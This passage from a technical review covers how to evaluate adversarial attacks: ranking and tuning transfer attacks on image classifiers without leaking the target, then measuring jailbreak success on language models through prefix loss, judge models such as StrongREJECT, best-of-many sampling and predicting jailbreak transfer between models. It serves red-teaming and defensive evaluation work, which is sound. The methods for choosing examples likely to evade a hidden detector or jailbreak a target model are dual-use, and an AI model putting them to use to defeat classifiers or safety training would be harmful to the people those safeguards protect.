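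The difference weakens one of their examples. Like Katzir and Elovici, they mention a person trying to trick an airport's face-recognition system, but that person can't swap their face for an easier one. Someone who has many malware files and needs any one of them to get past a detector can make full use of the ranking.

The high success rates also depend on how well the held-out models represent the target. In these experiments, the surrogate, the held-out models and the target all learned the same task from the same or similar data, and the networks had only ordinary training. The random-forest result shows how far the success rate could fall when the target is an unfamiliar kind of model. A defended target might cause a similar drop, because defended and undefended models respond very differently to attack.

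### Ordering starting images to save queries

A tester can get some of this benefit without any held-out models. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) considers an attacker who has many starting images and wants a certain number of successes with the fewest queries. The attack first sends the target one locally made example per image. If an example fails, the attack uses it as the starting point for a query-based attack.

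One approach to deciding which examples to send first ranked images by how many surrogates their examples fooled, then by how few attack iterations they needed. Local success soon stops distinguishing between images, but the number of iterations needed still varies. Ordering by local loss, or by the gap between the two highest class scores, worked about as well as counting iterations.

They tested the ordering on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and an adversarially trained target. The table shows the average number of queries over five runs.

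| Successes wanted | Ordinary surrogates, random order | Ordinary surrogates, easiest first | Robust surrogates, random order | Robust surrogates, easiest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.8 | 20.4 | 26.0 | 11.8 |
| 20 | 199.6 | 54.2 | 50.4 | 25.6 |
| 50 | 496.6 | 218.2 | 124.2 | 63.8 |

With ordinary surrogates, about half of the first 20 attempts in ranked order succeeded, compared with a tenth in random order. This advantage shrank later in the list, as expected once the easiest images were gone. Attacks using robust surrogates needed fewer queries even in random order, so a better surrogate and a better ordering both helped.

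There is less evidence that the ordering helps with targeted attacks on ImageNet. Suya and colleagues report that their full strategy needed 28 queries for the first success, against more than 15,000 when the attacker took images in random order and attacked each one exhaustively. But about three of the 100 local examples transferred directly, so sending them in random order would find the first success after about 25 queries on average (101/4). Nearly all the saving therefore came from trying transfer, which takes one query per example, before the query attacks, which take many more. The experiment had too few direct transfers to show much about the ordering itself.

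When a transfer attempt fails, the target's scores show how close the image came to succeeding, which helps the attacker choose which remaining image to attack next. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, getting ten more successes took 1,248 queries when images were ordered by these scores, 3,465 when they were ordered by local iterations, and 26,336 in random order. This measure needs a few queries, but the attacker has already made them in the transfer attempts.

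The target's scores are less useful when they come from unaltered photographs. In a query-based attack on ImageNet that started from the originals, attacking images in order of these scores took 32,490 queries to find the first success, compared with 22,178 in random order. Ordering by score did save queries when the attacker wanted more successes. Suya and colleagues suspect that ImageNet models fit natural photographs too closely for their scores to show how hard an image is to attack.

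### Who needs certainty and who needs a ranking

*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) still cites Katzir and Elovici for the view that reliable prediction is nearly impossible. That view is still fair for an arbitrary example on an unfamiliar target, but it is too pessimistic for the best examples in a large pool when the tester has local models similar to the target.

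Whether a ranking is good enough depends on how much is lost by failing compared with what is gained by succeeding. If a success gains G and a failure loses L, an attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success exceeds L / (G + L). For someone who loses nine times as much from being caught as they gain from succeeding, that threshold is 90%. The top 5% of ImageNet examples would exceed it on average, but the top 5% of road signs would fall far short. A person with one attempt against a hidden target can't tell which case applies, because the score ranks the examples without giving a tested probability of success against that target. They need certainty, or at least a reliable probability, and neither paper provides either.

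An evaluator with a few hundred queries can tolerate failed attacks and wants more successes for the same budget, so a ranking is enough. A defender should also care about the ranking. Levy and colleagues recommend testing a model on the examples an attacker would choose, because the average over all examples can make the model look much safer than it is. On ImageNet, the average attack success rate was 33%, but an attacker who chose examples well could succeed 98% of the time. But to estimate the success rate of ordinary attempts, the defender needs an unselected sample, since the top-ranked examples would greatly overstate it.

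## Tuning an attack's settings without the target

Every attack has settings (hyperparameters), such as the size of each step, the loss, and how much to alter the image in each iteration. The easiest way to choose them is to try several combinations on the target and keep the most successful. Researchers can do this because their "hidden" targets are usually public models on their own machines. If they then report the success rate on those same targets, it isn't a black-box result.

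Researchers commonly use the target models to tune their attacks. *S4ST* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compares its targeted attack with 12 others and marks nearly all of them as having used the target models for tuning.

### The best of 20 equal settings

Suppose a tester tries 20 settings on 100 images each, and every setting has a true ASR of 40%. The measured rates will scatter around 40% with a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of 20 such measurements is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean:

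40 + 1.87 × 4.9 ≈ 49%

The best-looking setting appears 9 points better than the rest, although all 20 are equally good. The expected maximum falls to about 43% with 1,000 images per setting and to about 41% with 5,000.

Errors are rarely independent, because testers usually run every setting on the same images, and an image that is hard for one setting tends to be hard for all of them. This correlation shrinks the false gain. If the errors of every pair of settings have a correlation of 0.75, the gain falls by half, to about 4.6 points.

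A second kind of error comes from the choice of target, and using more images can't remove it. Suppose the 20 settings are equally good on average across all possible targets, but each one's true ASR on a particular target varies with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best setting for one target will then be about 9 points above average on that target, a real advantage that disappears on a new target. Choosing by the average over nine unrelated targets would reduce this advantage to about 3 points.

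A study can avoid one of these errors and still make the other. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) chose its attack's step length using images held out from the main experiments, but on the same three architectures it later attacked. The effect was probably small, since the paper used one reasonable value for all three rather than the best value for each.

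Not tuning an attack's settings avoids leakage but can make the attack look weaker than it is. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* didn't search for the best settings on commercial services because that would have cost too much. It warns that its conclusions about individual attacks apply only to the settings it used, and that an attack might have done better with different ones.

### Three groups of local models

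A clean design uses three separate groups of local models. The attack computes its gradients on the first group. The tester tries every candidate setting on the second group, then runs the best one on the third and reports that result. The tester should also use different images for choosing the setting and for reporting the result. In the example above, the winning setting would score about 49% on the second group and, on average, 40% on the third.

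The third group works only if its results don't influence any choice. A tester who sees a disappointing result there and tries another setting is now using it as a second group, and needs new models for the report. The same applies if the tester uses those results to choose the surrogate, the stopping time, or which finished examples to submit.

The closest published example is *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023). Li, Guo and colleagues tuned attacks using 500 images and ten ImageNet models, with each model taking a turn as the surrogate while the others served as targets. They then tested the attacks on 5,000 different images, using both the original models and 15 new ones.

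The conclusions held on the 15 new models, with one exception. On the models used for tuning, the best attack left the targets with an average accuracy of 18.61%, while the LinBP attack, run on a ConvNeXt-B, left them with 18.81%. On the new models, LinBP came first. A tester who only wanted a strong attack would have lost little by choosing the one that did best in tuning, but a claim that it was the best attack would have been wrong.

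In an earlier step of the same study, however, Li and colleagues searched for the best combination of image alterations and optimisation methods, and reported its result on the same ten models they had used to choose it. With 5,000 images, chance would have inflated the result very little, but the combination could still have suited those models unusually well.

### How similar the second group can be to the first

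The estimate from the second group is too optimistic when its models resemble the surrogates more closely than the target does. Li and colleagues' results show how large this error can be. The table gives average ASRs for one attack, calculated here from their published accuracies. Every model classified all the images correctly before the attack.

| Models attacked | Made on a ResNet-50 | Made on a ViT-B |
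|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 and Inception v3 (older convolutional networks) | 94.7% | 67.6% |
| DeiT-B, BEiT-B and Swin-B (transformers) | 56.0% | 77.5% |

Suppose a tester uses the ResNet-50 as a surrogate and the two convolutional networks as the second group. The estimate would be about 95%, which is 39 points too high if the target is a transformer. The tester would also choose the wrong surrogate, because the ViT-B works better against transformers.

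Excluding models from the surrogate's own family, as Maho and colleagues did, wouldn't have prevented this error. VGG-19 and Inception v3 belong to different families from ResNet-50, but attacks transfer to them very easily. Grouping models by architecture also ignores differences in training. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share an architecture, yet Li and colleagues found that they performed quite differently as surrogates.

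*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends that organisations test a model with at least three surrogates, including at least one very similar to it and one that is not. It measures similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the internal activations of two models. A company can calculate CKA for its own unreleased model, but an outsider can calculate it only between local models, to check that the second group isn't full of near-copies of the first.

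There doesn't seem to be a tested threshold for how similar the second group can be to the surrogates. A cautious rule is to make the group at least as different from them as the target might plausibly be, and to report results for each kind of model separately, since an average would hide a gap like the one above. The group also needs several models, because Katzir and Elovici found that random starting weights alone can affect transfer.

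### When all the models share their training data

Three groups of models with different architectures may still have learned from the same images. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 earlier attacks and reports that researchers tested nearly all of them on targets that shared training data with the surrogates. An attacker targeting a company's private model usually wouldn't have surrogates that share its training data.

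To measure the effect, they collected about two million images from the web and used a small part of them to train their own surrogates, which recognised 2, 14 or 25 classes. The targets were public ImageNet models with 1,000 classes. For comparison, they also ran attacks from surrogates trained on ImageNet itself. The table shows how far the targets' accuracy fell, in percentage points.

| Surrogates | Web images, 2 classes | Web images, 14 classes | Web images, 25 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
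|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 33.6 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | Not reported | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | Not reported | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

Attacks tuned on surrogates that shared the target's data and classes did 4 to 14 points more damage than attacks tuned on the 25-class surrogates. Increasing the number of classes from 2 to 25 added 20 points for the first group of surrogates, but increasing it from 14 to 25 slightly reduced the damage for the last group.

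The ImageNet surrogates had the target's data and labels, but they had also learned from far more images, and the comparison can't separate these causes. The web surrogates had only about 1,000 training images per class, so some of their disadvantage may come from being weaker models. The evaluation also covered only six image classes. The results support the claim that shared knowledge inflates transfer, but a tester couldn't use the 4-to-14-point range as a correction elsewhere.

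Jalwana and colleagues also attacked their own web-trained models and found average accuracy drops of 31 points with 2 classes, 38 with 14 and 50 with 25. They conclude that models with fewer classes are more robust. But a two-class model that guesses at random is right about half the time, so its accuracy can fall less before reaching chance.

Skipping the target's image preprocessing gives the attacker another unrealistic advantage. Deployed classifiers often resize and crop images first, which can weaken the attack pattern. Li and colleagues found that restoring these steps reduced the targets' average error rate under one simple attack from 13.8% to 12.2%.

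### Giving every attack the same chance

Unequal settings can also make a new attack look better than an old one. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 23 attacks against 11 defences and judged only about half of the comparisons in earlier work to be fair.

Some attacks alter several copies of the image in each iteration and average their gradients, which takes more computation but gives a steadier direction. Papers introducing such attacks often compared them unfairly with older ones that used a single copy. When Zhao and colleagues gave all the attacks of this type the same number of copies, DI, the earliest, did better than every successor they tested.

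Li and colleagues found something similar with three attacks called VT, IR and TAIG. For each attack, they built a simple baseline that used the same kinds of image alteration and the same number of gradient calculations. The baselines did better than the attacks. So most of the benefit that the original papers credited to new ideas may have come from altering the images and averaging the gradients.

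Testing one setting at a time can also be misleading, because the settings interact. When Li and colleagues added the NAA method to a basic attack, the targets' average accuracy fell from 91.6% to 72.7%, the largest drop from any gradient method they tried. When they added it to their strongest combination of image alterations, accuracy barely changed, going from 42.4% to 42.6%.

To compare attacks fairly, a tester should give each one the same computing budget and number of tuning trials. Setting the same limit on the change to each pixel isn't enough. Zhao and colleagues found that, under the same limit, almost all the transfer attacks changed the image more noticeably than a standard baseline did, by five measures of visibility. If a tester chooses settings only by success, some of the apparent improvement may come from making the attack easier to see.

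Zhao and colleagues found that a defence can also overfit to the kind of attack used to develop it. DiffPure, which removes attack patterns by regenerating the image, beat adversarial training in its original evaluation but was surprisingly vulnerable to some transfer attacks.

### Two measures that need only the surrogate

A tester may not have enough suitable models for a second group. Liu and colleagues propose two measures that need only the surrogate. Both are for targeted attacks that randomly alter the image in each iteration, for example by resizing, rotating or recolouring it. The measures help the tester choose which alterations to use and how strong to make them.

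Self-alignment measures how well an alteration undoes overfitting to the surrogate. The tester makes adversarial images with a basic attack, which overfits badly, so the surrogate's internal representation of each adversarial image differs greatly from its representation of the original photograph. The tester then alters the adversarial images and checks how far their representations move back towards those of the originals.

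For each of 1,000 photographs, the tester lists its 100 nearest neighbours, meaning the other photographs that the surrogate represents most similarly, then does the same with the adversarial versions. Self-alignment is the average share of images that appear on both lists. If the lists share 40 images on average, the score is 0.40. Two random lists would share about 10% of their images (100/999), so a score of 0.10 is no better than chance.

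The method assumes that well-trained models represent the same kind of data in similar ways. Liu and colleagues checked this with the same neighbour score:

| Representations compared | Score |
|---|---|
| Surrogate and unseen models, original photographs | 0.42 |
| Unseen models, original photographs and adversarial images | 0.32 |
| Surrogate and unseen models, adversarial images | 0.12 |
| Surrogate, original photographs and adversarial images | 0.10 |

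A weak attack changes the unseen models' representations much less than the surrogate's. An alteration that moves the surrogate's representation back towards the original should therefore also bring that representation closer to an unseen model's. An attack that has to work despite the alteration should rely less on the surrogate's peculiarities.

The similarity also extended to models trained very differently, including CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and text, and DINOv2, which learned without labels. But a score of 0.42 leaves large differences between models, and two models that represent ordinary photographs similarly may respond differently to an attack.

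Self-transferability measures whether a finished attack still works on the surrogate after someone alters the image. If p is the surrogate's confidence in the class the attacker wants, then:

self-transferability = average of [p(altered adversarial image) − p(altered original)]

The average covers many images and many strengths of alteration. Suppose two settings both give the surrogate 99% confidence in the wanted class. After weak, medium and strong rotations, confidence is 80%, 60% and 40% with the first setting, but 50%, 20% and 5% with the second. If confidence on the rotated originals is near zero, the scores are about 0.60 and 0.25. The first setting therefore has higher self-transferability, even though local success is the same for both.

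### How well they agreed with unseen models

Resizing was the most promising of 12 basic alterations, as measured by self-alignment. In full attacks on 14 unseen ImageNet models, it also had the highest average targeted ASR, at 58.0%, compared with 48.8% for the next best. Self-alignment correctly predicted the best alteration, but this doesn't show how well it would rank the others.

The evidence for self-transferability is broader. Liu and colleagues calculated it for 40 configurations of 12 existing attacks and compared the scores with results on the same 14 models. Scores based on geometric changes, such as rotation and resizing, correlated strongly with transfer. Scores based on colour changes worked well for comparing versions of the same attack but poorly for comparing different attacks. Three older local measures, including the size of the surrogate's gradients, had much the same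 weakness.

They also used average self-transferability to tune their own attack, running 100 trials on 50 images. During the search, the local score mostly rose and fell with target ASR. The tuned attack averaged 83.0% on the 14 models, compared with 68.8% for the best existing alternative.

The 50 tuning images were among the 1,000 used for the final result. The overlap could have made little difference, because even if the attack had succeeded on all 50, its ASR on the other 950 would still have been 82.1%. Unequal tuning may matter more, since minor adjustments raised the ASR of DI, a competing attack, from 22.4% to 36.6%. Some of the attack's 14-point lead over the best alternative may therefore reflect more careful tuning.

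Face verification, in which a model decides whether two photographs show the same person, was a harder test. Face images vary less in scale than ordinary photographs, and developers usually train face models with fewer random alterations. The original tuning score correlated at only 0.37 with transfer to unseen face models. Removing two parts of the attack raised the correlation to 0.78, and basing the score only on resistance to resizing raised it to 0.97.

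A tester without the target couldn't rely on getting the highest figure. The idea of scoring only resizing came from earlier results on unseen ImageNet models, and Liu and colleagues left it out of their main experiments to keep them strictly black-box. A tester could have seen some sign in the local measures that face models behaved differently, and simplified the attack in response. But the tester would have needed results on other face models to learn that the original score had a correlation of 0.37.

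Liu and colleagues also ran the tuned attack on chest X-ray classifiers, defended models, commercial image services and models that accept both images and text, but they didn't report whether self-transferability would have ranked different settings correctly on those targets. The results on defended models give some reason to doubt it, since targeted ASR fell to 2.2% on one adversarially trained model. The measures are also untested for untargeted attacks, which have no target class whose confidence the tester could track.

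### Comparing the selection rules

A tester without access to the target can use an attack's published settings, or choose settings by their success on held-out models or by self-transferability. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the target ASR these rules achieve. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* tested robustness as a rule for choosing surrogates, not settings, and then used the defended model with median robustness by default.

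To compare the rules directly, researchers would give each one the same list of settings and have it choose a setting without access to the targets. They would then test every setting on the list against new targets. If the average setting reached 40% success and the best reached 60%, a rule that chose one with 55% would have gained three-quarters of the possible improvement over the average, a figure that a correlation across the whole list can't provide.

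## Loss and judged success in language models

Loss is less closely tied to success for language models than for image classifiers, even on the surrogate itself. With an image classifier, local loss and local success both concern whether the surrogate gives a wrong answer, although local success soon stops being informative. The usual loss for a language model measures how likely the model is to begin its reply with words the attacker chose, but an attack counts as successful when a judge finds the whole reply harmful and useful.

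### A loss for the opening of a reply

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. To calculate the reply-prefix loss, the attacker picks an affirmative opening for the reply. The loss on each token in the opening is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that token given the earlier tokens of the opening. The reported loss is usually the average over these tokens.

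In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) call the loss on a chosen affirmative opening a poor proxy for attack success. A model can produce the whole opening and then continue with a safe reply. The chosen openings also nearly all follow one rigid template, so a model that would naturally agree in other words looks more robust than it is. Studies from 2024 found that some low-loss attacks failed and some high-loss attacks succeeded on the same model, though lower loss still raised the odds of success.

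A defence can widen the gap between loss and judged success. R2D2, a model trained to resist attacks that optimise for a chosen opening to its reply, resisted other attacks of that kind fairly well. But it remained vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt. A tester who relied on the loss could easily have missed that weakness.

### How an average hides the first token

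Two invented prompts show what averaging over a 20-token opening can do.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss over 20 tokens | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Loss on the first token | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Mean loss on the other 19 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Chance that a reply starts with the intended token | 2% | 61% |

Prompt A has the lower average loss. Its total loss is 20 × 0.3 = 6.0, of which the first token accounts for 4.0, so the model has a probability of only e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, of producing that token. The losses on the other 19 tokens are low only because they are calculated as if the model had already produced the first. If the attacker kept optimising until those 19 tokens were certain, the mean loss would fall to 0.20, but the chance of the response starting as intended would still be about 2%.

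Whether 2% matters depends on how the model generates replies, which doesn't affect the loss. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely token, so its reply to prompt A would almost certainly start with a different token. If the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do, there is an 84% chance that at least one of 100 replies starts with the intended token.

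Scoring the first token separately would fix the averaging problem but would still measure wording, so a judge has to read the rest of the reply.

### What the judge counts as success

The cheapest judge searches the reply for refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, proposed scoring the content instead. Their judge is a language model that decides whether the reply refuses, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

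score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply that doesn't refuse but gets the lowest rating on both scales.

The judge was tested on 1,361 replies from four models to 17 kinds of jailbreak. The human score for each reply is the median of five labellers' scores. Bias in the table is the judge's average score minus the average human score. The last column compares how the judge and the humans ranked the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

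| Judge | Bias | Mean absolute error | Spearman correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT, small fine-tuned model | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.900 |

With 17 jailbreaks, a correlation of −0.39 could be due to chance, but phrase matching clearly failed to reproduce the human ranking. Souly and colleagues found a reason when they ran 37 jailbreaks on a model without safety training, which answers forbidden requests even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that made other models most willing to answer tended to make this model's answers worse, which phrase matching misses because it measures only willingness.

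The models in that test are old, but the problem persists. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) compared eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 requests each. Attacks that translated the request into a rarely used language ranked first by phrase matching, with a 96.0% success rate, but last when a language model applied the StrongREJECT criteria, with 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

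String matching can also undercount unsafe replies. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a string detector labelled under 1% of replies unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. Because the error can go in either direction, a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

### How good the better judges are

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on the same two sets of human-labelled replies. The StrongREJECT rubric agreed with the human labels on 89.5% of the first set and 93.0% of the second, which left out refusals. Only JADES, which splits each request into sub-questions and scores them separately, agreed more often, at 92.3% and 95.2%. The human labels also contain errors; the three annotators of the first set reached an agreement of 0.823, where 1 is perfect.

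Accuracy overstates how well a judge performs on the second set, because only 73 of the 330 replies were successes. A judge that labeled every reply a failure would be right 78% of the time. The judge from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, was right 85.5% of the time, but the published figures imply that it flagged about 85 replies as successes, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. Its measured ASR would be 26%, against a true 22%. The two kinds of error nearly cancel in the overall rate, but a tester would compare the loss with the labels of individual replies, where the errors remain.

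*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much harsher, concluding that judges do little better than chance when attacks, models and topics vary. Its human labellers rated only replies that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they agreed with the judge on 1,437 of 6,642 replies (22%), although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies. The sample leaves out the easy refusals and includes an attack that can try up to 10,000 times per request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. The result is therefore weak evidence about a judge's accuracy on ordinary replies, but it is a good reason to distrust a success found by searching until a judge flags a reply as harmful.

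*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that language models judge explicit harms such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

### The same judge on two models

A judge may make different errors on the surrogate's replies than on the target's. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two models are equally vulnerable and the judge is equally accurate on both. The two error rates below follow from the paper's other figures.

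| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True ASR | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Real successes that the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
| Failures that it counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Measured ASR | 46% | 60% |

Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on more than five million replies and found that the resulting attack success rates (ASRs) differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models.

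If the tester knows the judge's error rates, the average can be corrected. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and specificity is the share of failures it labels as failures. For model B, the formula gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50, the true rate. The tester estimates sensitivity and specificity from a sample of replies that people have labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that one such sample will work for several models, so labelling the surrogate's replies may not be enough to correct the target's rate. The formula also doesn't identify which individual labels are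 wrong.

### One reply or many

When a model samples its replies, a single reply to a prompt is like one toss of a coin. If each reply succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one success in K replies = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being judged a success, the chance of at least one success is 1% with one reply and about 60% with 90. Nguyen and colleagues measured this effect without an attack. With one reply per request, Llama 2's ASR on the 50 unaltered requests was 0% by all three of their judges. With 100 replies per request, it was 50% by the StrongREJECT criteria and 100% by phrase matching. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%.

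Published comparisons sometimes mix single-reply success rates with best-of-many rates. Chouldechova and colleagues describe one that compared an 89% ASR, counting the best of 392 replies, with 31% for a rival attack that got a single reply. In their own experiments on Llama 2, making the sampling more random left the single-reply rate near 20% over most of the range but raised the best-of-49 rate. Some prompts had moved from almost no chance of success to a small one, which hardly changes the average single-reply rate but makes at least one success in 49 tries much more likely.

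The choice between mean and maximum score can reverse a ranking of prompts. Suppose one prompt gets nine replies that score 0 and one that scores 1, while another gets ten replies that all score 0.4. The first prompt ranks higher by maximum score (1 against 0.4), but the second ranks higher by mean score (0.4 against 0.1).

Taking the maximum score over several replies also raises the chance that a judge's mistake is counted as a success. JADES, the best judge in Mu's comparison, wrongly passed 5.8% of failures in the first set. If such errors were independent, ten failed replies would give a 45% chance of at least one false success (1 − 0.942¹⁰). Errors on replies to the same prompt are probably correlated, so the real figure may be lower, but it grows with every extra reply. A mean doesn't have this problem, because its expected error doesn't depend on the number of replies.

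### How noise hides a relation

All this noise makes the loss look like a worse predictor than it is. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between prompts, which is also the correlation to expect between two equally good measurements of the same prompts. As *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains, error in either measure weakens the correlation between them. The standard formula, which *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses to work backwards to the true value, is:

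observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation between loss and success has a magnitude of 0.8, and the measurements have reliabilities of 0.6 for loss and 0.7 for success. The observed correlation would then have a magnitude of 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.52. The share of variance that one measure explains in the other would fall from 64% to 27%.

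The loss can be unreliable even though recomputing it gives the same value, because the attacker's choice of opening is arbitrary. If its reliability were 0.6, the losses for two equally sensible openings would correlate at 0.6 across prompts.

The reliability of success depends heavily on the number of replies per prompt. If half of the prompts succeed 10% of the time, the other half succeed 50% of the time, and the judge makes no mistakes, the variance between prompts is 0.04 and the variance of a single yes-or-no result is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. One reply per prompt therefore has a reliability of 0.04 / 0.21 = 0.19, while the mean of ten replies has a reliability of 0.70. With one reply, the true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.27, and a researcher could reasonably but wrongly conclude that loss hardly matters.

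According to *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), dividing an observed correlation by the square root in the formula recovers the true correlation only if the errors in the two measures are independent. Even then, the correction is only approximate for rank correlations, and it adds uncertainty when reliability is low. The errors are not independent if one judge both guides the attack and scores the result, which can make a relation look stronger than it is.

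The reliabilities are also easy to get wrong. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) calculated a common reliability coefficient of 0.5223 for a judge's verdicts. Error-free labels on the same replies gave 0.5231, so the coefficient measured a property of the set of replies and almost nothing about the judge. In the example above, a researcher who believed the reliabilities were 0.8 and 0.9 would correct 0.52 to only 0.61.

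With a perfect correction, a researcher could learn whether loss is related to a prompt's true chance of success, but the weaker, observed relation would still apply to a tester who has one loss value and will see one judged reply.

### What to record in place of loss

A local evaluator should sample a fixed number of replies to each prompt and record how many a content-based judge counts as successes. A count such as 7 of 20 measures the outcome that matters and can distinguish between prompts that all succeeded at least once. The sampling settings should match those that the target's users are likely to encounter. With 20 replies and a true success rate of 30%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to separate strong prompts from weak ones but too large to rank similar ones.

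The evaluator should keep every reply and its score, not just the total. Anyone can then calculate the mean, the maximum or the success rate within five tries, and apply a better judge later. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often can't repair a bad comparison because the original evaluators didn't keep such detailed records.

Some further records make the count easier to interpret:

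- The same number of replies to the unaltered requests, which separates the effect of the prompt from the effect of asking repeatedly.
- Human labels for a sample of replies from each model and attack. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 for any new method.
- The judge's version and threshold, and whether the same judge also guided the attack.

Sampling more replies to each request can't make up for testing too few requests. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval for its success rate on new requests of the same kind is 42% to 58%.

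The loss on each token is still worth recording as a diagnostic, with the first token's probability listed separately. If that probability is high but the judged replies fail, the model is probably recovering after a compliant opening. If the replies succeed despite a low probability, the model is agreeing in words other than the target's. The count of judged successes is also a better starting point than the loss for predictions about other models, where researchers have used a jailbreak's local strength as a predictor.

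## Predicting jailbreak transfer between language models

A count of judged successes measures a prompt's strength on the model where the tester ran it, but that strength often doesn't carry over to other models. Meade, Patel and Reddy, in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested adversarial triggers (token sequences optimised to draw unsafe replies) on 13 open models and found that transfer was poor and inconsistent. A tester therefore needs a way to tell which prompts will transfer, and between which pairs of models.

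### Strength on the surrogate and success on the target

Angell and colleagues looked for such a measure in 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They sent every model the same 10,329 prompts, made by applying 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. They collected ten replies to each prompt from each model, about two million in total, and used a StrongREJECT judge to score each reply from 0 to 1.

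A prompt's strength is the mean of its ten scores on the surrogate. The prompt counts as a success if the highest of its ten scores on the target exceeds 0.5. For each pair of models, the AUROC measures how well strength on the surrogate predicts success on the target.

Angell and colleagues also measured how similarly two models represent ordinary text. They ran 10,000 harmless instructions through each model and recorded its internal activations. For each instruction, they listed its 100 nearest neighbours, the other instructions with the most similar activations in that model. The similarity of two models is the number of instruction-neighbour pairs that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in at least one.

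If two models' lists share 40 of their 100 neighbours, for example, the similarity is 40/160, or 0.25. Lists that share 67 neighbours have a similarity of about 0.5, and lists drawn at random would share about one neighbour, for a similarity of 0.005. Angell and colleagues rarely saw a similarity above 0.5. They used harmless instructions so that the measure would not simply reflect how each model had learned to refuse.

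Jailbreak strength predicted success better for more similar pairs of models. No highly similar pair had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. In this sample, high similarity was therefore good evidence that the local ranking of prompts could be trusted, and low similarity was only weak evidence against it.

Twenty models make 380 ordered pairs but only 190 distinct data points, because the similarity is the same in both directions and Angell and colleagues averaged the two AUROCs. The averaging also hides any difference between directions. A pair with AUROCs of 0.9 one way and 0.6 the other would appear as 0.75, although only one of the two models would be a good surrogate for the other.

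Angell and colleagues report a much tighter relation among models with at least 14 billion parameters and take this as a sign that the effect grows with scale. Only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives 15 pairs, and three of the six are versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama. They also chose the layer to read activations from because it predicted transfer best, so the published relation is probably somewhat stronger than it would be in a new set of models.

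The prompts were fixed in advance, so the result may not extend to attacks optimised on a surrogate, which can overfit to it. Some strategies also work on most models, and some requests are easy to jailbreak on any model, which would raise the AUROC for every pair. It would be useful to compare strength on one similar surrogate with average strength on several local models as predictors of transfer. In the image experiments, three held-out models ranked examples far better than the surrogate's confidence did, and the same could be true for jailbreaks.

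### How much two closely related models share

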